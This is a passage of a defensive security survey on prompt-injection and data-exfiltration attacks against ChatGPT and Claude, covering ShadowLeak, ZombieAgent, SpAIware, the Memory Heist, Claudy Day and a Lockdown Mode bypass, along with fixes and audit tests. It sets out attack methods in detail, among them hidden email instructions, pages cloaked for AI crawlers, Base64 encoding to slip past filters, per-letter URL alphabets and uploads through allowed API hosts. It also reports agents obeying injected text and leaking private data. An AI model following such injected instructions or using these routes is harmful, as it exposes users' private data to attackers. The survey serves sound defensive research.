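A second control was meant to protect users when ChatGPT read a malicious page. Tenable found that ChatGPT opened pages using another model, called SearchGPT in its own replies, which had no access to the user's memories or conversation. To illustrate the separation, Tenable saved a memory asking for emojis in replies, and the browsing model's answers did not follow it. An injection on a web page should therefore have reached only a model that had no private data to leak.

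However, the browsing model's answer became part of the main conversation. Tenable planted an instruction on a page that made the browsing model end its answer with instructions for ChatGPT. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT read the conversation, found these instructions in what looked like its own earlier reply and followed them. Tenable calls this conversation injection. ChatGPT had the private data that the browsing model lacked, and it could write images and save memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how the firm used the same route both to plant memories and to steal existing ones.

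One demonstration in Tenable's report combined most of the findings. An attacker left a comment on a blog, and a user asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. The browsing model followed instructions in the comment and returned a summary with further instructions attached. The user couldn't see the added instructions because a display bug hid everything after the first word on the opening line of a code block. When the user replied, ChatGPT loaded a series of Bing links that spelled out private data.

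The browsing model never received the private data, and every link was on a domain that `url_safe` trusted. An auditor who tested the two controls separately could have passed both, even though the product leaked. The display bug hid text that appeared when the user copied the answer, so an auditor should save the raw response as well as a screenshot.

Tenable did most of this work on GPT-4o and repeated some of it on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. ThreatCluster's *Multiple ChatGPT Security Bugs Allow Rampant Data Theft*, a repost of an article from the news site Dark Reading, adds that the flaw in pre-filled prompt links also affected GPT-5. "None by March 2025" in the table means that Tenable's advisories, whose last entries date from that month, listed no fix.

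| Finding | Shown on GPT-5 | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a blog comment | Yes | None by March 2025 |
| Instructions on a site found through search | Yes | None by March 2025 |
| Pre-filled prompt link | Yes, according to ThreatCluster | OpenAI reported one on 11 July 2025 |
| Bing links that pass `url_safe` | Yes | None by March 2025 |
| Conversation injection | Yes | None by March 2025 |
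| Text hidden by a code block | Yes | Not stated |
| Instructions saved to memory | No, only on GPT-4o | None by March 2025 |

OpenAI fixed some of the flaws, but TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* notes that Tenable did not say which ones still worked on GPT-5. Tenable also had trouble reproducing some of its results, according to ThreatCluster. OpenAI may have fixed the flaws involved, or the model may have responded differently from one run to the next. The status of the Bing links is also unclear, because OpenAI strengthened the check around the month it released GPT-5 and Tenable doesn't date its demonstrations. Tenable gives no attack success rates.

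The search finding is a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim only has to use the assistant normally. Tenable built a website of humorous information about its own research team, called LLM Ninjas there, and asked ChatGPT about the team. ChatGPT found the site and followed the instructions on it. Tenable explains in *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) that its server recognised OpenAI's crawler from technical details in its requests. The server gave the crawler the hostile page and everyone else a harmless one. An investigator who opened the site in an ordinary browser would have found nothing wrong, so an audit needs a record of the text the model received.

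Tenable says this attack could target anyone who relies on AI search, but the demonstration used a topic with almost no competing pages. People who ask about a popular subject would probably be much harder to reach. Tenable's criticism of the underlying design seems stronger, because search rankings measure how relevant or popular a page is and were never meant to show whether its text is safe to give to a model.

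Rehberger's recommendations in Embrace The Red would have addressed the isolation failure more directly. He asked OpenAI to require the user's confirmation before ChatGPT saves a memory, and to stop it from calling tools automatically once the conversation contains untrusted material. For the second rule to work, ChatGPT would have to treat the browsing model's answers as untrusted too. A tester can check whether it does with a page that asks the browsing model to pass on a harmless request, such as ending the next reply with a canary. If the canary appears in the reply to the user's next message, the main model has followed an instruction from the page.

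### Prompts that arrive in a link

ChatGPT also accepts a prompt inside its web address, after the characters `?q=`, so a user can start a chat by opening a link. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reports that the page submitted this prompt automatically. A victim who clicked an attacker's link therefore sent ChatGPT a message that the attacker had written. Other parts of the address could set the model and start a web search.

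Pre-filled prompts need separate treatment in a threat model because they reach the assistant as the user's message, which the model is supposed to act on. Labels that mark web pages as outside material don't cover these prompts. If the link check also trusts addresses that the user supplied, as it did in Imperva's tests, an attacker might get an address approved by including it in the prompt. An attacker could also use the prompt to make ChatGPT summarise a hostile page, so that one click would lead to an indirect prompt injection.

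Tenable reported the flaw on 15 April 2025. OpenAI released a fix to 1 percent of users a week later, and on 30 April it said that all users had the fix. On 6 May Tenable found that the flaw was still there, and at OpenAI's request it suggested ways to fix it. On 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI replied that it had improved the link check and restricted automatic submission using the `sec-fetch-site` header.

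Browsers attach this header to each request to show whether it came from a page on the same site, a page on another site, or directly from the user, as when someone types an address. Scripts on a web page cannot change it. When a user follows a link from another site, ChatGPT can therefore leave the prompt in the text box for them to read first instead of submitting it automatically.

The header is less informative when a link doesn't come from a website. For example, the browser may report a click on a link in a mail program the same way as a typed address. A tester should therefore open the link from another website, a mail program and the address bar, and note each time whether ChatGPT submits the prompt.

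The available evidence doesn't show whether the July fix was complete. ThreatCluster reports that the flaw worked on GPT-5, which came out a month after the fix. If that's right, some way of triggering it must have survived. But Tenable's own demonstrations on GPT-5 don't include the pre-filled link, and its advisory lists no retest after 11 July.

### Apps and tools without the check

In December 2023 only ChatGPT's web app used `url_safe`, and the iPhone app had no such check. The web app asked OpenAI's server whether an image's URL was safe and then decided whether to load the image, so OpenAI would have had to add the same step to every other app. In Embrace The Red, Rehberger suggested that OpenAI might have chosen this design to display answers while the model was still writing them, and argued that a check on the server would protect every app at once.

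OpenAI released its macOS app in 2024 without the check, which the Android app also lacked. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack this allowed on a Mac, in which a web page planted a memory telling ChatGPT to add the user's messages to the address of an invisible image. ChatGPT then leaked those messages in every new conversation. Rehberger reported the full attack in June 2024, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in September with version 1.2024.247, nine months after adding the check to the web app.

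The fix stopped the images from carrying data out, but a web page could still plant a memory. Rehberger had reported that problem on its own in May, and OpenAI had closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. Other researchers have since tested the weakness in more detail.

Tools for developers and staff can have the same gap. Companies that build assistants on OpenAI's models can read their assistants' conversations in a log viewer on OpenAI's website. For *OpenAI API Logs*, the security firm PromptArmor built a mock tool that checked bank customers' identities using six data sources. One source contained an injected instruction. The model followed it and wrote an image address containing a customer's personal and financial details. A second model, which screened the answers, blocked this one, so the tool itself leaked nothing.

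When the tool blocked the answer, it also flagged the conversation for review, which made it more likely that someone would open it in OpenAI's log viewer. When a developer did, the viewer rendered the blocked answer, loaded the image and sent the customer's details to the attacker's server. The tool could have removed images from its answers, displayed them as plain text or used a content security policy, but PromptArmor points out that these defences protect only the tool's own screen. It found the same problem in several of OpenAI's preview screens, where developers test assistants before release, and in a starter app that OpenAI gives to developers.

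To test the link check's coverage, an auditor lists every screen that can display the model's output, including logs, previews and the pages where staff read user feedback. The auditor stores an answer with an image address that contains a canary, opens the answer on each screen and watches the server for requests. The auditor has to repeat the test whenever the company releases a new app, as the macOS version showed.

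PromptArmor submitted its report through Bugcrowd on 17 November 2025 and answered several rounds of questions. Bugcrowd closed the report as "not applicable" on 4 December. OpenAI learned of the flaw only when PromptArmor published it. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI reopened the case and said a fix was under way.

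## ChatGPT's rules on exact web addresses after ShadowLeak

The `url_safe` check applied to images and links that an app displayed. ChatGPT can also open pages itself, and OpenAI sends those requests from its servers. In September 2025 the security firm Radware published *ShadowLeak*, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses. Radware got around that rule, and in January 2026 OpenAI described a stricter one.

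### ShadowLeak

The victim in Radware's test had connected Deep Research to Gmail and web search. The attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions, for example in white text on a white background. When the victim asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read this email along with a genuine one about an employee. It took the employee's name and home address from the genuine email and requested a URL on the attacker's server that contained both. The victim clicked nothing and saw no sign of the request.

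Radware's researchers needed several attempts to make the attack work. The agent refused a plain instruction to send the data, and refused again when the email claimed that the user had asked for the transfer. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools and learned that one could request a page directly. They could also read parts of the model's reasoning, which helped them see why attempts failed. Emails that told the agent to use this tool and keep retrying worked some of the time, but the agent sometimes left out the personal details. The final version told the agent to encode the details in Base64 first, supposedly for security, although Base64 only rewrites data as a string of ordinary characters and anyone can reverse it. This version succeeded in every repeated test.

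This is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker learns how the defence behaves and revises the attempt after each failure. As with Comet, an auditor who stopped too early would have wrongly passed the product.

Radware believes the encoding worked because the software that sent the request received only a harmless-looking string. A filter that searches outgoing requests for names and addresses would often miss such a string, and a model can disguise data in many other ways. A rule about which exact web addresses the agent may open avoids this problem, because the software doesn't have to recognise private data.

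The published success rates differ. Radware's companion advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), reports that a simple instruction with a plain address worked in roughly half of the firm's runs. In OpenAI's own tests, an attack using an email that matches Radware's worked half the time. Neither company says how many runs it made, and the figures may describe different versions of the email or the product.

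OpenAI's servers made the request, so the victim's employer had no record of it. Monitoring software on the company's computers or network would have shown an ordinary ChatGPT session. To see such a request, an auditor has to control the receiving server and read its log, or get a log of the agent's requests from OpenAI.

Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

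### ZombieAgent

Under the first new rule, ChatGPT opened web addresses only exactly as it had received them and refused to add anything to them, even when told to. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* presents the rule as OpenAI's response to attacks like ShadowLeak. The rule may be the same change as the tightening of `url_safe` that Rehberger noticed around August 2025, although neither he nor Radware connects the two.

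The rule stopped the model from writing data into an address, but the model could still choose which address to open. On 26 September 2025, Zvika Babo of Radware reported an attack that used this choice. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email containing 37 ready-made addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space. The email told ChatGPT to find a piece of private information and open the addresses that spelled it out. ChatGPT leaked the name "Zvika Doe" in nine requests, without altering any address. Schwartzman had leaked an age range the same way in 2024, but a full alphabet lets an attacker leak almost any text.

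Requests can reach a server in the wrong order, so Babo prepared a separate address for each character at each position in the text. An "a" in first place had a different address from an "a" in fifth place. Nine positions and 37 characters require 333 addresses.

He also used ChatGPT's memory to make the leak persist. OpenAI had two rules against this. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, which links it to an outside account such as Gmail, it couldn't use memory in the same chat. It also couldn't open an attacker's address that it found in memory. But the first rule didn't stop ChatGPT from reading its memory first and using a connector afterwards.

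Babo put his instructions in a file. When the user shared the file, ChatGPT saved two instructions as memories. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The addresses stayed in the email, so the rule about addresses in memory didn't apply. From then on, ChatGPT leaked data before answering, even in new chats.

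A tester can check for this gap by saving a harmless instruction in ChatGPT's memory to look up a particular test email. The tester then opens a new chat, asks an unrelated question and sees whether ChatGPT contacts Gmail. A second trial should use the connector first and the memory afterwards, because a product may block only one order.

Radware demonstrated two further kinds of harm. In one, ChatGPT sent email addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which forwarded the same hostile email to each address. In the other, Babo altered a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led it to give harmful advice that no limit on outgoing requests would have prevented.

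Bugcrowd's staff reproduced the attack on 30 September and passed the report to OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after Babo first reported it, and Radware published the details on 8 January 2026. Radware doesn't describe the fix, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI blocked lists of addresses in general or only Babo's use of them.

### The guarantee of January 2026

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI explained its new rule in a blog post and a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The rule relies on a crawler, a program that finds public web pages as a search engine does and records their addresses in an index. ChatGPT can load a page or image automatically if OpenAI's software first finds its exact address in that index.

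The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. If it collected addresses from chats, an address containing someone's private data could enter the index and count as public. An auditor can test whether chats are kept separate from the index by creating an unpublished address that contains a canary, opening it in one chat despite the warning, and checking some days later whether another account can load it without a warning.

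OpenAI argues that an address that was already public, independently of any conversation, is "much less likely" to contain a user's private data. The ShadowLeak request would have failed this test, because the crawler could not have seen an address built from a private email's contents.

The rule also makes redirects less dangerous. A public address may still forward ChatGPT to another site, but the model can't add private data to the address on the way. OpenAI's second reason for preferring this rule to a list of trusted sites is that a strict list would cause frequent warnings, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

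If the address isn't in the index, OpenAI treats the link as unverified and either has the agent try a different website or shows the user a warning. The warning includes the address and a notice that opening it may share information from the conversation. The user can then copy or open the link.

OpenAI states one guarantee. When the agent loads a page, image or other resource, it should not end up "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". The company lists four things that the rule does not automatically guarantee:

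- that the content of a page is trustworthy
- that a site won't try to manipulate the user
- that a page contains no misleading or harmful instructions
- that browsing is safe in every possible sense

The guarantee is also limited to leaks that happen "quietly", so OpenAI has not broken it if data leaks after a user reads the warning and opens an unverified link.

None of the four exclusions mentions the method Babo used. If all his addresses were public, each would pass the check without containing private data, but the sequence would still spell out a name. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red that OpenAI's technical paper does discuss this leak. He also believes that once an address appears in a user's message, ChatGPT accepts it for the rest of the session. If this applies to pasted text, Schwartzman's attack might still work. Anthropic uses a comparable exact-address rule for Claude.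 In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison describes the rule and a hole that another researcher found in it.

### How much a choice of addresses can reveal

As in Schwartzman's attack, one choice among *N* addresses carries at most log₂ *N* bits. Over *k* requests there are *N*ᵏ possible sequences, so an attacker who can see every request learns at most

*k* × log₂ *N* bits.

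One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. In Babo's example, *N* is 37 and *k* is 9, which gives 9 × 5.21, or about 47 bits, enough to identify one text among about 130 trillion. The formula covers only the choice and order of the addresses. An attacker who could also control the timing of the requests might learn a little more.

Under the public-index rule, an attacker first has to get the addresses into OpenAI's index. Rehberger expects this to be easy for anyone with a larger website or blog, which probably has 36 indexed pages already. He adds that an attacker could use thousands of pages and tell the model what each one stands for. Doubling the number of addresses adds only one bit per request, but with 1,000 addresses, two requests can reveal a six-digit login code.

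Rehberger suggests that OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from visiting the same full address twice in a session, or could store each response for a few minutes and reuse it, so that a repeat visit never reaches the site. Either limit would interfere with an attack that uses one address per letter, because the attacker would see each letter only once.

However, a ban on repeats barely lowers the bound. ChatGPT would have 37 choices for the first request, 36 for the second and so on down to 29 for the ninth, which still allows about 45 bits. "Zvika Doe" has no repeated characters, so Babo's own example would work unchanged. For longer texts, his separate addresses for each position get around the ban, since ChatGPT never needs to open the same one twice.

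A limit on the number of requests has a much larger effect, as the table shows.

| Limit | Addresses (*N*) | Requests (*k*) | Most that can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 9 | About 47 bits |
| No address twice | 37 | 9 | About 45 bits |
| Three requests | 37 | 3 | About 16 bits |
| Three requests, larger set of addresses | 1,000 | 3 | About 30 bits |
| No live requests | Any number | 0 | 0 bits |

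Rehberger also notes that requests may arrive out of order. If an attacker knew which nine of the 37 addresses ChatGPT had opened but not their order, the bound would fall to about 27 bits. An attacker who used different addresses for each position wouldn't have this problem.

A cap of three requests would be impractical for Deep Research, which has to read many pages. OpenAI could instead cap requests to each site, but an attacker could spread the addresses over several sites. Any cap above zero would still let one bit leak, which may be enough for an attacker to learn whether an inbox mentions a merger or an illness.

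The bound is the most that could leak, and a real model may leak less because it loses its place or opens the wrong page. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports that, in local tests of an agent that previewed links automatically, splitting a secret over several requests reduced the main measure of leakage by 73 percent. But Radware reported a 100 percent success rate for an improved version of ZombieAgent, so an auditor shouldn't rely on the model making mistakes.

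In the same tests, safety checks on the agent's written answer missed 95 percent of the successful attacks, so a server log is much better evidence. To measure the leak in ChatGPT, a tester could publish one page per character on their own site and wait until ChatGPT loads the pages without a warning. The tester would then openly ask ChatGPT to visit the pages that spell a canary string. The log would show how many characters arrive before ChatGPT intervenes, and a second run with a repeated letter would show whether it reuses stored pages.

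Rehberger considers the new rule a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex, but he doesn't think it solves the problem. When he wrote this, he hadn't recently tested whether OpenAI already used either of his proposed limits.

### Where the rule applies

Rehberger had warned that OpenAI's developers might not apply the rule everywhere. In March 2026 OpenAI gave a partial list of where it applies the rule, which it calls Safe Url. The list includes page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, the agent Radware had attacked.

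Bookmarks probably need the check because an agent could save an address containing private data, and the data would leak when the user later opened the bookmark. Search queries can carry data too. A tester would need to repeat the Atlas checks in the desktop app and Chrome extension that replaced Atlas. The March list omits the log viewer where PromptArmor had shown a leak four months earlier.

For Canvas and ChatGPT Apps, which run small programs inside ChatGPT, OpenAI instead uses a sandbox, an isolated environment that detects unexpected communication and prompts the user for consent.

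During 2026, researchers also found ways for data to leave ChatGPT without a page request that the rule could check. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a leak from the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had restricted this environment's direct internet access, but code could still send data through DNS, the system that computers use to look up the numeric address behind a domain name. A lookup for a subdomain normally reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so code could leak private data by putting it in the subdomain's name. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February.

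Another Check Point attack worked without connecting to an outside server. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* explains that OpenAI kept different users' code environments apart but connected them all to one internal service for software packages. Check Point found that one account could write data into the service's records and another could read it. In the demonstration, ChatGPT copied information from a victim's Gmail into these records, and the attacker's account collected it there. The only visible sign was a small notice that ChatGPT had used Gmail. OpenAI has since taken the service out of use.

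The sandbox for small programs also had flaws. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, summarises an attack by Parameter Labs on HTML previews, which appear to be the successor to Canvas. Code in a preview could escape into the main ChatGPT page, read a signed-in user's private data and send it out through an image address. The victim only had to open a shared ChatGPT link. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability and paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison thought rather low for such a serious flaw.

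### Lockdown Mode and its bypass

The optional Lockdown Mode adds a stricter limit on top of the rule. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the network that OpenAI controls. This sets *k* to zero for browsing, regardless of how many addresses an attacker has prepared.

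As of December 2026, OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* also lists Deep Research and agent mode as disabled, and users can't approve network access for Canvas code. Memory works as usual, and the setting doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI warns that data could still leak through those apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

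Check Point found such a leak in HTML previews. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, the sandbox required the user's approval before a preview could contact an outside site, and ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window. But code in a second frame inside the preview could use the browser's original function for opening popups. The popup opened outside the sandbox, where the restrictions did not apply.

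Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes this as a zero-click attack in the desktop app and dates OpenAI's fix to 18 September 2026. The flaw reached the press in November, when The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that OpenAI had patched it. A tester who tried only the browsing tool would have found no live requests and missed this leak. Tests of Lockdown Mode also need to cover previews and code execution, with a server that records both DNS lookups and page requests.

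## Claude's web fetch tool and access to past conversations

OpenAI checks each address against a public index. Anthropic's rule let Claude fetch addresses from more sources, which until July 2026 included any page Claude had already opened. In *The Memory Heist* (2026), developer Ayush Paul describes how he used this to extract personal details from Claude's memory.

### Two kinds of memory

Paul examined claude.ai, Anthropic's chat assistant, which gave the model private data in two ways. Once a day, it condensed the user's recent conversations into a summary of a few paragraphs and added that summary to every chat. Claude could also search the full history with a tool named `conversation_search`.

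The summary of past conversations is already in the context when Claude opens a hostile page, so an injection can use it without another tool call. The summary contains only what the summary process kept, but a search of past conversations can retrieve a whole conversation on a chosen subject. A tester should therefore plant two canaries, one in a fact the summary is likely to keep and one in a minor detail of an old chat.

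Claude can also work out facts that the user never stated. In *The Read-Only Lie*, a post drafted with AI assistance, the blogger dyb reports that Claude inferred Paul's home town from the name of a high school hackathon. Deleting a fact from memory may not be enough if Claude can reconstruct it from other details.

Paul considered the memory system itself secure. He wanted to know what would happen when the same assistant could browse the web.

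### Who controls each source of an address

Claude opens web pages with a tool called `web_fetch`. Paul first asked Claude to visit a server he owned, but the request failed because Cloudflare, which handled his site's traffic, had added a file telling automated visitors to stay away. A tester who stopped there would have mistaken Cloudflare's control for Anthropic's. After Paul removed the obstacle, Claude's visit appeared in his log.

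He then asked Claude to open an address on his site that ended in his name. This time Anthropic's own control blocked the request. `web_fetch` had a provenance rule, and an address could satisfy it in any of three ways:

- the user's message contained it
- a web search had returned it
- a page that `web_fetch` had already retrieved linked to it

Willison had run a similar test in the consumer app in September 2025, which he reported in *Claude API*. Claude couldn't open an address it had constructed, and he concluded that the tool couldn't be used to exfiltrate data. He was right about constructed addresses, but the test didn't cover addresses supplied by a hostile page. An auditor has to ask who controls each approved source to find that gap.

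The user normally controls the first source, their own message. However, people paste text that strangers wrote, as in Schwartzman's attack on ChatGPT, and some links fill in a message for them. Willison pointed out that products built on Claude also often put emails or documents in the same field as the user's words. The developer version of the tool also accepts addresses from the output of the developer's own tools. If one of those tools reads a mailbox, anyone who can email the user can supply an address.

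A search engine chooses the addresses in search results. It has usually found them before the conversation begins, so they can't contain text from it. An outsider could still publish one page per letter, as Tenable did with Bing links, and try to get Claude to find them all. Paul didn't need to do this because the third source was much easier to use.

The owner of a web page chooses its links, and can do so while Claude is browsing, after seeing which page Claude last requested. By accepting these links, Anthropic let the owner of a hostile site approve addresses on that site.

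### Spelling a name with links

Paul built a page with one link for each letter and one for the hyphen. When Claude opened `/a`, his server generated a page linking to `/aa`, `/ab` and so on. He openly asked Claude to spell his name this way, and it made ten further requests, from `/a` to `/ayush-paul`. `web_fetch` allowed all of them because each address had appeared as a link on the previous page.

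Paul's server created only the pages that Claude requested, so it didn't need a list of ready-made addresses like the 333 that ZombieAgent needed. A fixed site with a page for every ten-character string would have about 206 trillion pages. The order in which the requests arrived didn't matter, because each address repeated all the earlier letters and the last one contained the whole name.

The limits on repeat visits that Rehberger proposed for ChatGPT would not have stopped this, because Claude never needed to open any address twice. OpenAI's public index probably would have stopped it, since the pages did not exist until Claude requested them. A cap on requests would also have helped, because each choice among 27 links can reveal at most about 4.75 bits. Anthropic lets developers set such a cap but applies none by default. The developer tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters,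 which limits the length of a single chain of links, although a site could start another.

So far Paul had tested only the link check, with Claude's cooperation. In an attack, the instructions would have to come from the page itself. Simple injections were unreliable, and Claude treated a fake loyalty scheme as suspicious. Paul then made the site look like a coffee shop behind a Cloudflare security check. The fake check supposedly required AI assistants to identify their users by following the links. Claude sent Paul's full name, employer and home town to his server. Paul does not report how often the attack succeeded. Trail of Bits had earlier used fake security checks against Comet in the same way.

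The page also behaved differently for Claude, much as Tenable's site had for OpenAI's crawler. Every web request includes a user agent, a line of text that identifies the program making it, and Claude's contains "Claude-User". According to Willison, Paul's site showed the fake check only to visitors whose user agent included that text, which made the attack harder to spot.

A tester can request a suspicious page twice, once with a browser's user agent and once with Claude's, and compare the results. If they differ, the site is treating Claude specially. Matching results don't rule this out, because the site may still recognise Claude by the network address of Anthropic's servers, so the tester also needs a record of what `web_fetch` returned.

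### What the fix cost

Anthropic stopped `web_fetch` from opening links on the pages it retrieves. Willison reported the change on 15 July 2026, six days after Paul published. Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already identified the problem internally. It's unclear how long before his report that was.

Since the fix, Claude can't follow a link from a table of contents to the right chapter, or from the first page of a list to the second, unless a search returns the address or the user pastes it. This restricts a large part of ordinary browsing and matters most for research tasks, where the user doesn't know in advance which page has the answer.

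dyb suggests a compromise in which Claude may follow links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. This would restore the use of documentation and other long sites. It would also stop an attack from a site that Claude found through search, but a user who asked about the coffee shop by giving its address would have approved the attacker's links. dyb's other suggestion is to look for a series of requests in which each address is one character longer than the last. An attacker could avoid that pattern by giving the pages unrelated names.

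In June 2026, before the fix, Anthropic's documentation for developers also listed fetched pages as an approved source. Developers who use the tool in their own products should check whether it still follows links. They can give Claude a page with one link, ask it to open that link and watch the server's log. The test only works if the link's address is not in the request, since Claude could otherwise open it as one the user supplied.

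### Hidden text in a pre-filled prompt

Paul's attack began only when Claude visited his site. An attack published four months earlier put the instructions directly into the user's message. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026), a report for the security firm Oasis Security, describes this earlier attack, which combined three flaws and was named "Claudy Day".

Like ChatGPT, claude.ai accepts a prompt inside a link. It puts the prompt in the text box and waits for the user to press Enter, which should give the user a chance to notice anything strange. Luz found that the box did not display text inside certain HTML tags, but claude.ai still sent that text to the model. A user could therefore submit hidden instructions along with a short, harmless request. The full message appeared in the conversation afterwards, when Claude might already have acted on it. An auditor can test for this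 by hiding a canary in a tag and comparing the text box with the message that claude.ai sends.

As with ChatGPT's pre-filled prompts, the hidden text reached the model as part of the user's own message. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. The prompt asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences depend on what the user intends, and because the prompt came from the user, those defences had nothing unusual to detect.

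The second flaw was an open redirect on claude.com, which forwarded visitors to any address placed after a fixed prefix. Google requires the address shown in an ad to match the host the ad links to. Because the link began at claude.com, an attacker could show that address and still send people to the prepared prompt. Luz demonstrated this in Google's ad preview. Someone searching for Claude would have seen an ad that appeared to link to the official site.

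For the last step, Luz needed a way to send data out. `web_fetch` was unsuitable because it was available only from the second message and Claude refused suspicious-looking addresses. But Claude could also run code in a sandbox that could contact a few hosts, including api.anthropic.com, the API developers use to run Claude in their own software. The hidden instructions told Claude to find an earlier conversation about health, save part of it as a file and upload the file to the attacker's Anthropic account.

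### Why an allowed host can deliver data to an attacker

A host name identifies the company that runs a server, but not which of that company's customers will receive the data. With Anthropic's API, that depends on the API key, a password-like string sent with each request. Luz's prompt included a key for an account the attacker had opened for free. The sandbox checked the host name, correctly found that it was Anthropic's, and let the file through.

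The same thing can happen with any allowed host where an outsider can open an account and retrieve what arrives there, as Rehberger did with ChatGPT data on windows.net. Code execution makes the problem worse because code can log in with the attacker's credentials and send whole files. Luz gives a limit of 500 MB per file, far more than fits in a web address.

Different functions on one host can also carry different risks. Luz first considered sending the stolen text to Claude as a prompt, using the attacker's key, but Anthropic doesn't let account holders read back the prompts sent with their keys. Uploading the text through the Files API, which stores documents, did work. The attacker couldn't download the uploaded file directly but could ask Claude to read it out.

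Anthropic's engineers now call an entry on such a list a "capability grant", because it permits everything that software can do through the host. An auditor therefore has to check what each host lets a visitor do, as well as who owns it.

Rehberger had reported the API route in October 2025. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how a hostile document could make Claude copy the user's latest chat into a file and upload it to Rehberger's account. The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for some time, partly because the document contained a visible API key. Claude became more willing to comply when Rehberger mixed in harmless code.

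The network setting that allowed the upload was called "package managers only". Programmers download software from package managers such as npm and PyPI, but the first host on the setting's list of allowed hosts was Anthropic's API. Rehberger warned that other hosts on the list might allow similar attacks. Anyone can create an account and publish files on npm, PyPI and GitHub, so an auditor should also try to upload a canary to a test account on each.

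SecurityWeek noted that the attack requires network access. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* listed network access as off by default for new Enterprise organisations and on by default, with the package-manager setting, for Team customers. An audit of one plan may therefore not apply to another.

Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic later did much the same in Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the rest of the user's machine. A proxy, a program that inspects network traffic, now checks each request from the virtual machine to Anthropic's API and allows it only if it carries the token Anthropic issued for that session. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from somewhere else.

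Anthropic placed this check inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A tester can test the check with two accounts of their own. While logged in to one, they give Claude a key for the other and ask it to upload a file containing a canary. If the canary appears in the second account, the check has failed.

### What Anthropic fixed, and what remained open

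Rehberger submitted his report through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, on 25 October 2025. Within an hour, he received a reply that closed the case as a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. On 30 October Anthropic said this had been a mistake and that such leaks did count as security vulnerabilities.

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the flaw remained and the same route worked in the new product. Hidden text in a document made Cowork upload a loan estimate from the user's folder without asking for approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, it also got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to leak customer records. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but had not fixed the flaw.

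Anthropic gives no date for the Cowork fix, but its post describing the proxy was new when Willison (2026) linked to it on 30 May. So Cowork users had protection by then, seven months after Rehberger's report. The post doesn't describe the same change for claude.ai, where Rehberger found the flaw.

Oasis Security's publications also leave the matter unclear. Luz's *Claudy Day* (2026), a blog post last updated on 27 May, still described Anthropic as working on the API route and the open redirect. Luz may have updated another part of the post without checking that sentence. A later report, Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, describes the redirect-based ads as fixed but the API route as still usable.

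That report also describes a special link that opened the Claude Desktop app and submitted the prompt automatically, so the user no longer had to press Enter. The app folded long messages, which hid the hostile part below the visible lines. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.1.2321, which fills in the prompt and waits for the user to send it.

| Flaw | Reported by | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
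| Files API upload from claude.ai | Embrace The Red, October 2025 | No confirmed fix |
| Files API upload from Cowork | PromptArmor, January 2026 | Fixed by 30 May 2026 |
| Hidden text in a pre-filled prompt | Luz, March 2026 | Fixed before publication on 18 March 2026 |
| Open redirect on claude.com | Luz, March 2026 | Oasis Security later reported that Anthropic had dealt with its use in ads |
| Prompt links that Claude Desktop submits automatically | Oasis Security | Fixed in version 1.1.2321 |
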